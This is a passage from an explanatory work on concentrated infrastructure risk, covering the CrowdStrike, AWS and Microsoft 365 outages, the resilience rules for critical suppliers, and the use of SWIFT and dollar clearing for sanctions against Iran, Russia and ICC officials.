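Most of the failures described so far began with an intruder, a large loss or a lie. A software or cloud provider can also stop thousands of organisations at once by accident. CrowdStrike did so in July 2024 when it released a faulty update to its security software. Amazon did so in October 2025 when it deleted the address of one of its own databases, and Microsoft did so in November 2026 when a defect froze the servers that carry its customers' email. Each company published an account of what had gone wrong.

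### CrowdStrike: one field too many

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. Customers could choose to run a slightly older version of the program, in case a new one had faults. But CrowdStrike also sent out small files, often several a day, describing newly discovered methods of attack, and customers could not delay these files.

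According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of August 2024, one type of file had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The mismatch had existed since February but did no harm at first, because every earlier file had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. The file that CrowdStrike released at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July had a specific entry in that field, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value and read memory past the end of its list. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they also used wildcards, and the tool that checked new files missed it because it was built on the wrong assumption that Falcon supplied all 21 values.

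When an ordinary program reads invalid memory, only that program crashes. Falcon ran partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, where security software can observe everything else on the machine and malware has trouble switching it off. When code in the kernel makes the same error, Windows stops the whole computer to avoid damaging data. Falcon also loaded early during start-up, before an attacker's software could, so many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

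CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had gone to every Windows machine that was online with a recent version of Falcon, because CrowdStrike released such files to all customers at once. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included hospital terminals, bank servers and the computers at check-in desks.

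CrowdStrike had a corrected file ready, but computers that crashed during start-up usually couldn't download it. In most cases somebody had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the bad file by hand. Many companies had encrypted their disks, so the technician also needed a 48-digit recovery key for each machine, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. About 99% of CrowdStrike customers' Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes began.

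The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover 10–20% of that. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, estimated its losses at $500 million and sued CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike replied that its contract limited any liability to a few million dollars, and pointed out that other airlines had recovered much faster. CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription revenue in the following months, which may reflect the quality of the product or the difficulty of replacing it on thousands of machines.

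### Amazon: the address that vanished

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power from groups of data centres called regions. Programs in its oldest region, Northern Virginia, use the domain name system to look up the addresses of DynamoDB, a widely used database service. The addresses change constantly, so Amazon had automated the updates. One program, the planner, drew up successive plans of which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the enactor, carried out the plans. They worked independently so that the service could survive losing one or two of them.

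Amazon's summary of the event describes how two enactors, here A and B, undid each other's work late on 19 October 2025:

1. Enactor A picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays.
2. The planner produced many newer plans, and enactor B applied the latest.
3. Enactor A finally reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the latest plan with its own, which was now very old. It did not repeat its check.
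4. Enactor B started its routine clean-up and deleted all very old plans, including the one that A had just applied.

The main address now pointed to nothing, and the leftover records stopped the enactors from correcting it. Engineers repaired it by hand, and programs could find DynamoDB again after just under three hours.

The wider outage lasted much longer. Amazon's system for managing rented servers kept its own records in DynamoDB. When the database came back, the system tried to reconnect to all its physical machines at once and became overloaded, so customers could not start new servers. Later, new servers started before they had received their network settings. Automatic health checks marked them as faulty and repeatedly took them out of service and put them back. Engineers switched off this automatic failover at 9.36 a.m. Pacific time. Customers could start servers normally by 1.50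 p.m., 14 hours after the first errors.

Customers thousands of miles away had trouble too, because some of Amazon's worldwide services depended on Virginia. For example, some users of Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, could not log in from any region because the software looked up their user groups in Virginia. A company with all its own servers in Europe could also fail if its login provider or payment processor relied on servers in Virginia. The page where customers ask Amazon for help switched to another region as planned, but it still failed because a system holding account information returned incorrect data. Amazon had designed the page to bypass that system only if it stopped responding.

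The outage affected Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, British banks and the British tax authority. CyberCube, which models such losses for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. Amazon turned off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it had fixed them.

A similar fault hit the internet company Cloudflare in February 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that a clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. The job withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, a quarter of those in the affected service, before engineers stopped it.

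### Microsoft: a defect that waited for a busy day

Microsoft 365 includes the Exchange Online email service, the Teams chat and meeting program and other office tools. Users reach their mailboxes through gateway servers that direct traffic. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), in its final version of 20 November, traced the outage of 12 November to a Windows defect in those gateways. The defect affected only a configuration used by Exchange Online, so it never put ordinary Windows customers at risk.

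The defect, present since July, made servers unresponsive under heavy load. The load rose on 12 November because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways, and it was the busiest time of day in North America. Microsoft judged this combination to be within normal limits, and it would not have caused an outage without the defect. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a Microsoft executive who attributed the freezing to "lock contention", in which many tasks wait for the same resource and delay each other. *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* (iTnews) reports that Microsoft's test laboratories had not revealed the problem, partly because the newer servers in live use were more vulnerable than those in the labs.

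When gateways stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining ones. This is normally the right response, but here it overloaded healthy gateways too. Citing Microsoft's preliminary review, Kehoe (2026) reported in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* that more than four in five gateways had stopped responding at the worst point. The review also found that nearly 14% of capacity had been out of service beforehand.

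A simplified example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose there are 100 gateways. A sound gateway can run at full capacity, but the defect freezes any gateway running above 80%. One unit of load is the work a sound gateway does at full capacity.

| Event | Working gateways | Total load | Load on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary morning | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Maintenance removes 14 gateways | 86 | 60 | 70% |
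| Teams traffic arrives | 86 | 65 | 76% |
| North American peak | 86 | 70 | 81% |
| Ten gateways freeze and the rest take over their work | 76 | 70 | 92% |
| Another 20 freeze | 56 | 70 | 125% |

By the last row, even gateways without the defect would fail. But if the operator had turned away 2 of the 70 units of work at the peak, each gateway would have run at 79% and none would have frozen. This technique, called load shedding, would have refused about 3% of users for an hour and kept the service running for everyone else. Microsoft had a system for containing such failures, but it failed too, according to *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026).

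The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day. Microsoft did not declare it resolved until early on 14 November, after clearing a backlog of email (365Fanatic's summary of the final report, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*). Most delayed messages arrived, but some never did (Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026)).

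Confusion among the engineers probably prolonged Microsoft's outage. Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) describes memos showing that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate Teams chats and struggled to keep track of what they had decided. Teams was one of the disrupted services. Microsoft now aims to resolve any worldwide failure within an hour.

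Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, wrote that 450 million users lost their inboxes. That is roughly the number of paid business accounts, and the true figure must be lower because the severity varied by region and some people had partial access. Tony Redmond, who writes a handbook for Microsoft 365 administrators, began receiving email again after nearly 18 hours (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

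As a result, some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, New Zealand paused visa processing, and Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email. Haranas lists police departments, schools and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected customers. Complaints about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their usual level, which Kehoe attributes to people who blamed their own provider when their messages to Outlook users bounced. There is no reliable estimate of the total cost, though one Microsoft reseller spoke of "millions and millions of dollars lost".

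### Whether AI-found flaws played a part

Microsoft's outage was one of several that week. On 13 November, a router problem at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) disrupted radar and radio links, which led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. United Airlines, Apple and an internal National Security Agency network also had failures.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said on 17 November that officials had ruled out cyberattacks. Deutscher reported him as saying that the authorities believed the outages had happened because companies were patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of software flaws over the preceding months, and administrators make more mistakes when they have less time to prepare each patch.

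This plausibly explains why outages have become more likely, but it is harder to confirm for the two largest that week. At Microsoft, maintenance, rerouted traffic and a busy hour exposed a defect that dated from July. The company said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had caused the failure (Castro, 2026, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*). An FAA contractor blamed incompatible routers. Some of this work may have been part of a hurried patching programme, but neither company has said so.

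Delaying updates to test them longer also carries risk, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on machines that haven't been patched. Companies have to weigh the small chance that an update will take down all their systems against a chance of a break-in that grows with each day they wait.

### How safety features spread the damage

The mechanisms that spread these failures were meant to make customers safer. CrowdStrike sent files to all customers at once so that a new kind of attack on one would not succeed against the next. Amazon ran three enactors in case one failed. Microsoft rerouted traffic so that users would not notice a broken server.

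Automatic failover works well when faults are rare and unrelated. If one server in a hundred breaks down, the other 99 each take on about 1% more work. Failover becomes dangerous when the remaining servers share the same weakness and the extra load exposes it, or when the check that triggers failover is wrong, as when Amazon's health checks removed healthy servers. An automatic system can then cause damage in seconds that a confused operator would take hours to cause.

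Engineers therefore put limits on automatic systems. After its outage, Amazon said it would cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A cap of 20%, for example, would leave some faulty servers in use if more than 20% failed, but it would also stop a mistaken check from removing every server. Providers can also divide their customers among separate groups of servers and block traffic from moving between them. If Microsoft had split its gateways into ten such groups, an overload in one might have cut off only a tenth of its users. However, each group needs its own spare capacity, and a fault small enough for the whole system to absorb may bring down a single group.

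### What staged release can catch

In a staged release, a provider sends an update to a small share of machines, checks that they keep working, and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The fault became apparent within minutes, so waiting an hour would have been more than enough. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers decide when to receive them.

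Releasing an update in stages delays protection against attacks already in progress. If the update goes to 1% of customers, then 10%, then 100%, with an hour between stages, nine out of ten customers get it two hours late. That delay seems minor for most files, and a provider can shorten it in an emergency. But staff have the least time to test in an emergency, so a rule that allows exceptions for urgent updates will often fail to cover the riskiest ones.

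Staged release would have done little about the other two outages. The Amazon failure came from a rare coincidence of timing in software that had been running normally, not from a new release. Microsoft could have introduced its defective code over several weeks in the summer and seen nothing wrong, because the servers froze only under a load they did not reach until November. Finding such a defect requires overloading real servers of the current type, which providers are reluctant to do while customers are using them.

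Staging also delays repairs. Radar Digital's *Microsoft declares Code Red after Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that in another incident Microsoft took up to six days to distribute an urgent fix worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with a target of one hour. One way to reduce this delay is to restore the previous version instead of writing a new one. Microsoft did so in October 2025, after a faulty configuration spread through the network that directs traffic to its Azure cloud. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes how the company blocked all further changes and restored the "last known good" configuration in phases, so that the recovering servers would not all take on full traffic at once. Going back is not always possible, however, and after several months many later changes may depend on the faulty one.

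### Service credits

Cloud providers promise a level of availability in their contracts and credit the customer's next bill if they miss it. Under Microsoft's published terms, a customer gets back 25% of the month's fee for Exchange Online if availability falls below 99.9%, 50% if it falls below 99% and 100% if it falls below 95%. November has 720 hours, so an outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes leaves availability at 96.7% and earns a 50% credit. A full refund would have required more than 36 hours of downtime.

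Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, $10 of its monthly bill for each employee is for email, and each employee lost two hours of work, worth $40 an hour, because of the outage.

| | Per employee | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Lost working time | $80 | $80,000 |
| Service credit | $5 | $5,000 |
| Loss the company bears | $75 | $75,000 |

The credit covers about 6% of the loss. A hospital that cancels an operation, or a firm that misses a bid deadline, loses far more and gets the same $5 per employee. Customers also have to claim the credit. Office Watch's *Microsoft Code Red* (2026) reminded businesses in early December that claims were due that month, and warned that Code Red, Microsoft's name for its internal repair programme, does not guarantee customers anything.

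Small credits can still add up for the provider. If customers claimed $5 for every one of 450 million accounts, Microsoft would owe $2.25 billion. It will presumably pay much less, since many customers were only partly affected and many others will not claim. The usual defence of low limits is that a provider liable for all its customers' losses would have to charge much higher prices. Small shops would then help pay to protect airlines, which can insure themselves. This is a reasonable argument about who should pay after an outage, but low limits leave the provider with too little financial reason to prevent one, as with DigiNotar, and governments have turned to supervision instead.

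### DORA and the British regime for critical third parties

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage the risks of their computer systems, test them, report serious incidents and keep track of the suppliers they depend on. It also lets the EU's financial supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly.

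The EU's financial supervisors published their first list of critical technology providers in November 2025. The 19 companies included the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and several telecoms and data centre companies. The list did not include CrowdStrike or any company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can rent such models through the three big clouds.

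A 2023 law lets Britain's Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators published their rules for these suppliers in November 2024, but designation came slowly. In July 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) still described the designation of major cloud and AI providers as something commentators expected. According to Kehoe, the Treasury had designated Microsoft by the time of the November outage.

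The rules indirectly affect even AI developers that have not been designated. Shelby explains that DORA treats an AI system supporting a financial service like any other information technology, so the bank using it must test it and plan for its loss. British firms must likewise decide how long each important service could be down before the harm became intolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit. Shelby argues that a limit measured in hours does not catch a model that keeps answering on time while its answers get worse. AI models also have ordinary outages, as Anthropic's Claude did several times in August.

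Regulators have limited power over designated providers. EU supervisors can fine a provider that refuses to give them information or let inspectors in, but they can only recommend changes to its systems. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to stop using it. British regulators can also restrict a critical provider's business with financial firms. It is hard to imagine either using these powers against Microsoft, for the same reason that browser makers could not drop Symantec overnight. Inspections and published criticism may still be useful, since an inspector can ask before an outage whether anyone has tested the gateways at full load.

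Both regimes also cover only the financial sector. If a supervisor persuades Microsoft to fix its gateways, every customer benefits, but neither regime makes anyone responsible for asking how long a hospital or a city council could manage without email.

### Whether firms would do better on their own

Providers can reply to much of this criticism, with good reason, that most organisations would run their own systems worse. A service whose only outage in a year lasts 23 hours and 50 minutes is available 99.7% of the time. To match that, a company's own mail server would have to be down for less than two hours a month, including time lost to failed disks and upgrades that went wrong. Many small firms with one part-time administrator could not manage it. Microsoft had other outages in 2026, so its real figure is lower, but the comparison probably still favours it for most customers. Organisations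 that run their own machines also have expensive failures. In a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, cited by Haranas, 57% of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000.

When one hospital's own server fails, its staff can phone a neighbouring hospital whose systems work, but on 12 November the neighbours were often down at the same time. A second provider offers some protection, but a hospital then has to pay for and maintain both. A cheaper precaution is to keep a list of phone numbers and a copy of urgent documents somewhere that doesn't depend on the main provider.

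Leaving the cloud would also give organisations less independence than they might expect, because most would install the same few programs. In early 2021, attackers used newly discovered flaws in Microsoft's Exchange software to break into mail servers that organisations ran themselves. The attacks affected an estimated 30,000 or more organisations in the United States, but not customers of Exchange Online, the cloud version. Most of the 8.5 million computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed in 2024 belonged to the organisations using them, whose own staff had to repair them in person.

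## SWIFT and dollar clearing as tools of state pressure

Microsoft accidentally cut off its customers' email in November 2026. A government can also make an intermediary cut off a particular customer deliberately, while still serving everyone else normally. The most visible cases are in international payments, many of which depend on the Belgian message carrier SWIFT and a few large banks in New York.

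### How a dollar payment travels

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT, now written Swift) transmits payment instructions but never holds or moves the money. According to Swift, more than 11,000 banks, other financial institutions and companies in over 200 countries and territories use it. It is a cooperative under Belgian law. Its member institutions elect its 25 directors, and the central banks of the main Western economies and Japan oversee it.

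A dollar in a foreign bank is usually a claim on a bank in the United States. Suppose a Turkish mill owes a Brazilian farm $1 million for cotton. The mill's bank in Istanbul keeps its dollars in an account at a New York bank, called its correspondent. The farm's bank in São Paulo has an account at a different New York bank.

| Step | Who can see the payment | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The mill asks its Istanbul bank to pay | The Istanbul bank and Turkish authorities | The Istanbul bank |
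| 2. The Istanbul bank sends a Swift message to its correspondent | Swift, and any government that can demand its data | Swift, by disconnecting the Istanbul bank |
| 3. The correspondent checks the names and takes $1 million from the Istanbul bank's account | The correspondent and US authorities | The correspondent |
| 4. The correspondent pays the other New York bank through CHIPS, a private clearing system, or the Federal Reserve's Fedwire | Both New York banks, the system's operator and US authorities | Either New York bank or the operator |
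| 5. The other New York bank checks the names, adds $1 million to the São Paulo bank's account and notifies it through Swift | The second New York bank, Swift and US authorities | The second New York bank |
| 6. The São Paulo bank credits the farm | The São Paulo bank and Brazilian authorities | The São Paulo bank |

The checks in steps 3 and 5 compare the names with a sanctions list kept by the US Treasury. If a name matches, the bank must freeze the money or reject the payment.

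A bank can work around losing Swift more easily than losing its correspondent. A disconnected Istanbul bank could still send its instruction by telex or courier, which would be slow and easier to forge, and its correspondent might accept it. If the correspondent refuses to pay, no message will help, because only the correspondent can change the balance. The two foreign banks could settle in another currency, or use a third foreign bank that moves dollars between them on its own books. But the third bank normally keeps its own dollars in New York too, and would put them at risk.

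### Hubs, panopticons and chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, which gives some governments power over the rest. A newcomer gains most by joining the network with the most members, and each new member makes it more attractive to the next. Once nearly everyone has joined, a rival has to persuade many users to switch at the same time. Hubs can form this way without anyone planning them. European and American banks founded Swift in 1973 partly because they feared depending on a messaging system that the future Citibank was developing. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London.

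A government with legal or physical control over a hub can watch the traffic passing through it and cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call the first ability the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can observe every inmate, and the second the "chokepoint effect". To use either, the government also needs laws and agencies capable of exercising that control. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought the United States could watch internet traffic but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off from the internet. They expected the United States and its allies to be able to both monitor Swift traffic and cut others off from Swift, as long as they agreed.

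Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, suggests that countries were less wary of joining networks that could be used against them, such as Swift, because private firms had built these networks and governments took years to discover their uses. By contrast, he writes, the state's visible role in gas pipelines and transport made potential members more cautious. In 1997 the European Commission treated Swift as a monopoly that had to open its network more widely, which made still more banks dependent on it. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, argues that such legal decisions created the conditions for governments to use Swift as a weapon.

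### Reading the messages after 2001

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked Swift for access to its records. Swift initially refused, saying that it was a carrier, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas for Swift's data. Swift was in a weak position to resist because it kept a complete copy of its records at a data centre in Virginia. It secretly complied but negotiated some safeguards, including a rule that analysts could search the data only in terrorism investigations. The banks' customers knew nothing about the programme until The New York Times revealed it in June 2006.

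Belgium's privacy commission found that year that Swift had broken data protection law, though it later took a milder view. Swift then opened a data centre in Switzerland and from the end of 2009 stopped copying messages within Europe to Virginia, so the United States needed European consent to read them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 but accepted a revised one that summer, after senior American officials lobbied hard for it.

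The programme continued after it was exposed, partly because European governments received some of the results. A joint American and European review in 2013 counted more than 2,100 reports passed to European authorities. That count does not measure how many attacks the data helped to prevent, but the European Commission still considered the programme important and efficient in 2017.

### Iran, cut off in 2012 and 2018

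Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used Swift in 2010. In January 2012 an American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, accused Swift of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. Days later, a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have let the government impose sanctions on Swift. In March the European Union banned Swift from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions, and Swift disconnected them, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented".

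Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, but the disconnection from Swift doesn't account for the whole drop. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the United States threatened banks elsewhere that handled payments for it. The negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme provide better evidence of how much the disconnection mattered to Iran, because its foreign minister made lifting the Swift ban a priority. Many of the banks returned to the network after the EU removed them from its sanctions list in January 2016.

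In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement and announced that American sanctions would return. The EU, which still supported the agreement, has a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to obey certain foreign sanctions. That August it extended the statute to cover the renewed American sanctions. Swift nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks in November.

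When campaigners wanted it to cut off Russia and Israel, Swift (2014) said it would not disconnect institutions "as a result of political pressure". It now calls the 2018 suspension "regrettable" and says it acted to protect the stability of the financial system. Admitting that it was obeying American sanctions could have exposed it to penalties under the blocking statute. Its website's answer to whether it has ever disconnected banks for sanctions purposes lists 2012, 2022 and 2025, but omits 2018.

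Farrell and Newman had expected Washington to need European agreement to use Swift as a chokepoint, and Swift's 2018 suspension of Iranian banks is evidence against this. Their theory can explain the suspension if dollar clearing is a more important hub than Swift. Swift is in Belgium, but its directors come from large banks that need dollar accounts, and the United States had threatened to penalise Swift if it kept the Iranian banks. Iran's oil exports fell from around 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to well under a million by mid-2019, mainly because buyers feared American sanctions.

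### BNP Paribas and the fear of losing dollars

In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in the United States to evading sanctions and agreed to pay $8.97 billion. It had moved more than $8.8 billion through American banks for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. France allowed most business with these countries, but the American authorities had jurisdiction because the payments passed through New York.

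BNP's staff had hidden the customers by leaving their names out of payment messages and passing transactions through other banks. Cover payments, as they worked at the time, made this easier. The sending bank gave the customer's details directly to the receiving bank, while the New York bank got a separate instruction that could name only the two banks. Swift, which had no part in the prosecution, had changed the format in 2010 so that this instruction could also include the customer's details, which let the New York banks see whom they were paying for.

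American prosecutors and regulators decided the case, despite appeals from the French president. BNP reported a loss of €4.3 billion for the quarter, and New York's banking regulator barred parts of the bank from clearing certain dollar payments for a year. Other banks may have worried more about the ban than about the large fine, because a big international bank would lose much of its business without access to dollars.

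Suppose a European bank earns €500 million a year from business that needs dollars and could earn another €2 million a year from Iranian customers. If serving the Iranians creates a 1% chance of losing a year's dollar business, the expected loss is €5 million. The bank will turn them away even if its lawyers think serving them is legal.

Many banks did become more cautious. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, though low profits and stricter money laundering rules also contributed. Small countries with few banks, such as some Caribbean and Pacific islands, had the most reason to worry about losing their connections. BNP was still facing legal consequences in October 2025, when a New York jury ordered it to pay $20.75 million to three Sudanese refugees who said its services had helped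 their government commit atrocities. BNP said it would appeal.

### Russian banks from 2022

According to Banking Day, Britain in particular pressed Swift to cut off Russian banks in 2014, but Swift refused to act without a legal order. The EU issued one after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, in consultation with Britain, Canada and the United States. Swift disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March and three Belarusian banks on 20 March, with more following on 14 June (Swift 2022). The EU initially spared Gazprombank, which handled payments for the natural gas that Europe was still buying.

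The rouble lost about a third of its value against the dollar within weeks, but recovered by the end of April. Russia's economy shrank by less than 2% in 2022 on revised figures, compared with the 8.5% that the International Monetary Fund had forecast. Most of the early damage probably came from the freezing of some $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which happened at about the same time. Russian companies also had other ways to pay. The yuan's share of payments for Russian exports rose from less than 1% before the invasion to about a third two years later.

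American pressure on foreign banks had a clearer effect. In December 2023 the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that helped finance Russia's arms industry. Several Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments, even in yuan, and in March 2024 China's exports to Russia were about 16% lower than a year earlier. The banks could process payments without Swift or the dollar, but they still needed dollars for their other customers.

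The EU had more Russian banks disconnected from Swift in March 2025. That month Russia made reconnecting its state agricultural bank a condition of a Black Sea security deal, according to Leave Russia, a project that tracks companies' dealings with the country. In July the EU turned its ban on messaging services for Russian banks into a ban on almost all transactions with them, because a bank without Swift could still do business by other means.

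### Whether overuse drives countries away

Critics of financial sanctions warn that each use gives other countries another reason to leave SWIFT and dollar clearing. China has gone furthest in building an alternative. Its Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, settles payments in yuan and can also carry the payment messages. In *China’s Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System*, García Herrero (2026) calls the disconnection of Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022 the turning point for CIPS, because banks then began to see the system as insurance against exclusion.

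CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg calculation reported in ifeng's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). At the end of August it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect members, and about 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions could use it, according to People's Daily Online's *الصين توسع شبكة المدفوعات عبر الحدود بشكل متزايد* (2026). Average daily volume reached a record in March 2026 after American attacks on Iran, then fell by more than a quarter by May. Volume set a new daily record in August. In *China is coming, slowly, for the dollar*, Hoffman (2026) judged that the spring increase now looked permanent but small.

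The dollar's share of Swift payments has nevertheless risen since the invasion of Ukraine. In January 2022, just before the invasion, the dollar accounted for about 40% of payments by value and the yuan for 3.2%. In October 2026 the dollar's share was 51.3%, the euro's was a record low of 20.82%, and the yuan's was 2.95%, according to RIA Novosti's *Доля евро в расчетах через SWIFT достигла исторического минимума* (2026). Part of the dollar's rise probably reflects a change in how euro payments are recorded. In trade finance, which includes the letters of credit that banks issue to guarantee payment for goods, the dollar's share was 82.74% in the spring and the yuan's was 5.99%, according to Swift's *Global Currency Tracker* (2026).

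These figures understate the yuan's share because they miss payments that don't use Swift. Steil reports in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions* that an estimated 80% of CIPS payments still came with a Swift message in 2022. Only direct members of CIPS can use its own messages, and their number has risen from 139 to 193 since 2024. Ding (2026) reports in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* that China's central bank governor puts the yuan's share of global payments at 6% to 7% when CIPS and transfers within banks are included. Even by the governor's figure, the yuan's share of payments is much smaller than China's share of the world economy, which is about 19%.

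The volume is still far smaller than in dollar clearing. Over roughly 205 working days, $27.4 trillion comes to about $134 billion a day, while CHIPS alone settles close to $2 trillion a day. FXC Intelligence (2026) noted that CIPS still relied on Swift messages for a large proportion of its transactions. China also restricts moving money across its borders, so a foreign company that accepts yuan may find the currency hard to invest or exchange. García Herrero describes the result as a closed loop, in which Chinese institutions issue yuan debt, buy it and clear the payments. Other channels are smaller still, although *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet* (Wu, 2026) reported two transfers of more than $1.7 billion each on mBridge, a platform for central banks' digital currencies.

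The critics are therefore probably right about the direction of change but too pessimistic about its speed. The United States is likely to lose information before it loses the power to exclude. When a payment message moves from Swift to CIPS, American investigators can no longer find it in Swift's records, but a Chinese bank that handles the payment still has dollar accounts to protect. Drezner adds that these powers are hard to control. American sanctions in 2018 nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium producer Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, an outcome the US government had neither expected nor intended.

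### Europe's attempt with INSTEX

France, Germany and Britain tried to build their own payment channel after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement. In January 2019 they founded INSTEX, a company that would let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money across Iran's border. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and an Italian firm bought Iranian pistachios, the Italian firm would pay the German firm through INSTEX. An Iranian counterpart would arrange for the Iranian medicine buyer to pay the pistachio seller.

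INSTEX completed one transaction, a shipment of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020, and its shareholders decided to close it in 2023. The scheme required roughly equal trade in both directions. Iran's main export was oil, which Europeans had stopped buying for fear of American sanctions, so there was little money in Europe to pay European exporters. The shareholders also accused Iran of blocking transactions, while Iran blamed Europe for not putting enough money in.

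INSTEX is evidence that a new payment channel can't protect the companies that use it from US sanctions. A German manufacturer with customers in Texas could lose them by trading with Iran, however the Iranian money reached it. INSTEX is often cited as proof that alternatives to the dollar are hard to build, but it is weaker evidence for that. CIPS has a better chance because China is a very large trading partner and many CIPS users already have reasons to hold yuan.

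### Enforcement or failure

Supporters of sanctions argue that Swift did not fail when it disconnected Iranian and Russian banks, because it never promised to be neutral between a government and those who break its laws. Swift is a Belgian company, and its members have always known that it must obey EU law. They add that a network that ignored the law would be useful to arms dealers and terrorists, and that cutting off a bank is a milder response to an invasion than going to war.

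A strong defence of the 2012 and 2022 disconnections is that the EU adopted and published its rules openly, and the banks could challenge them in court. In January 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the sanctions against Bank Mellat, one of Iran's largest banks, because the evidence did not support them. But the sanctions stayed in force during an appeal, which the EU lost only in 2016. Customers who had done nothing wrong also suffered, since Iranian importers had trouble paying even for medicine, which the sanctions exempted.

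The defence is much weaker for the secret use of Swift's data before 2006 and for the 2018 suspension. Bank customers couldn't challenge a programme they didn't know about. In 2018 no European law required Swift to suspend the Iranian banks, EU policy opposed it, and Swift cited no legal decision that the banks could appeal. An intermediary is fairly predictable when it obeys a public order from a court or legislature with authority over it, but less so when it acts on a threat from elsewhere, because its members can't learn in advance what might get them excluded.

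### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on staff of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eight judges and three prosecutors, including the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The US government argues that the court has no authority over Americans or Israelis because neither the United States nor Israel is a member. The court and most of its member states regard the sanctions as an attack on judicial independence.

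The sanctions targeted individuals rather than banks, so Swift had no role. They forbid American companies to provide services to those individuals, and Europeans rely on these companies for much of daily life. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. He and the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost also lost the use of their credit cards, since Visa and Mastercard are American. Some European banks closed sanctioned officials' accounts even though European law didn't require it, for the same reason that banks turned away legal Iranian business. The Associated Press reported that Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and switched to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

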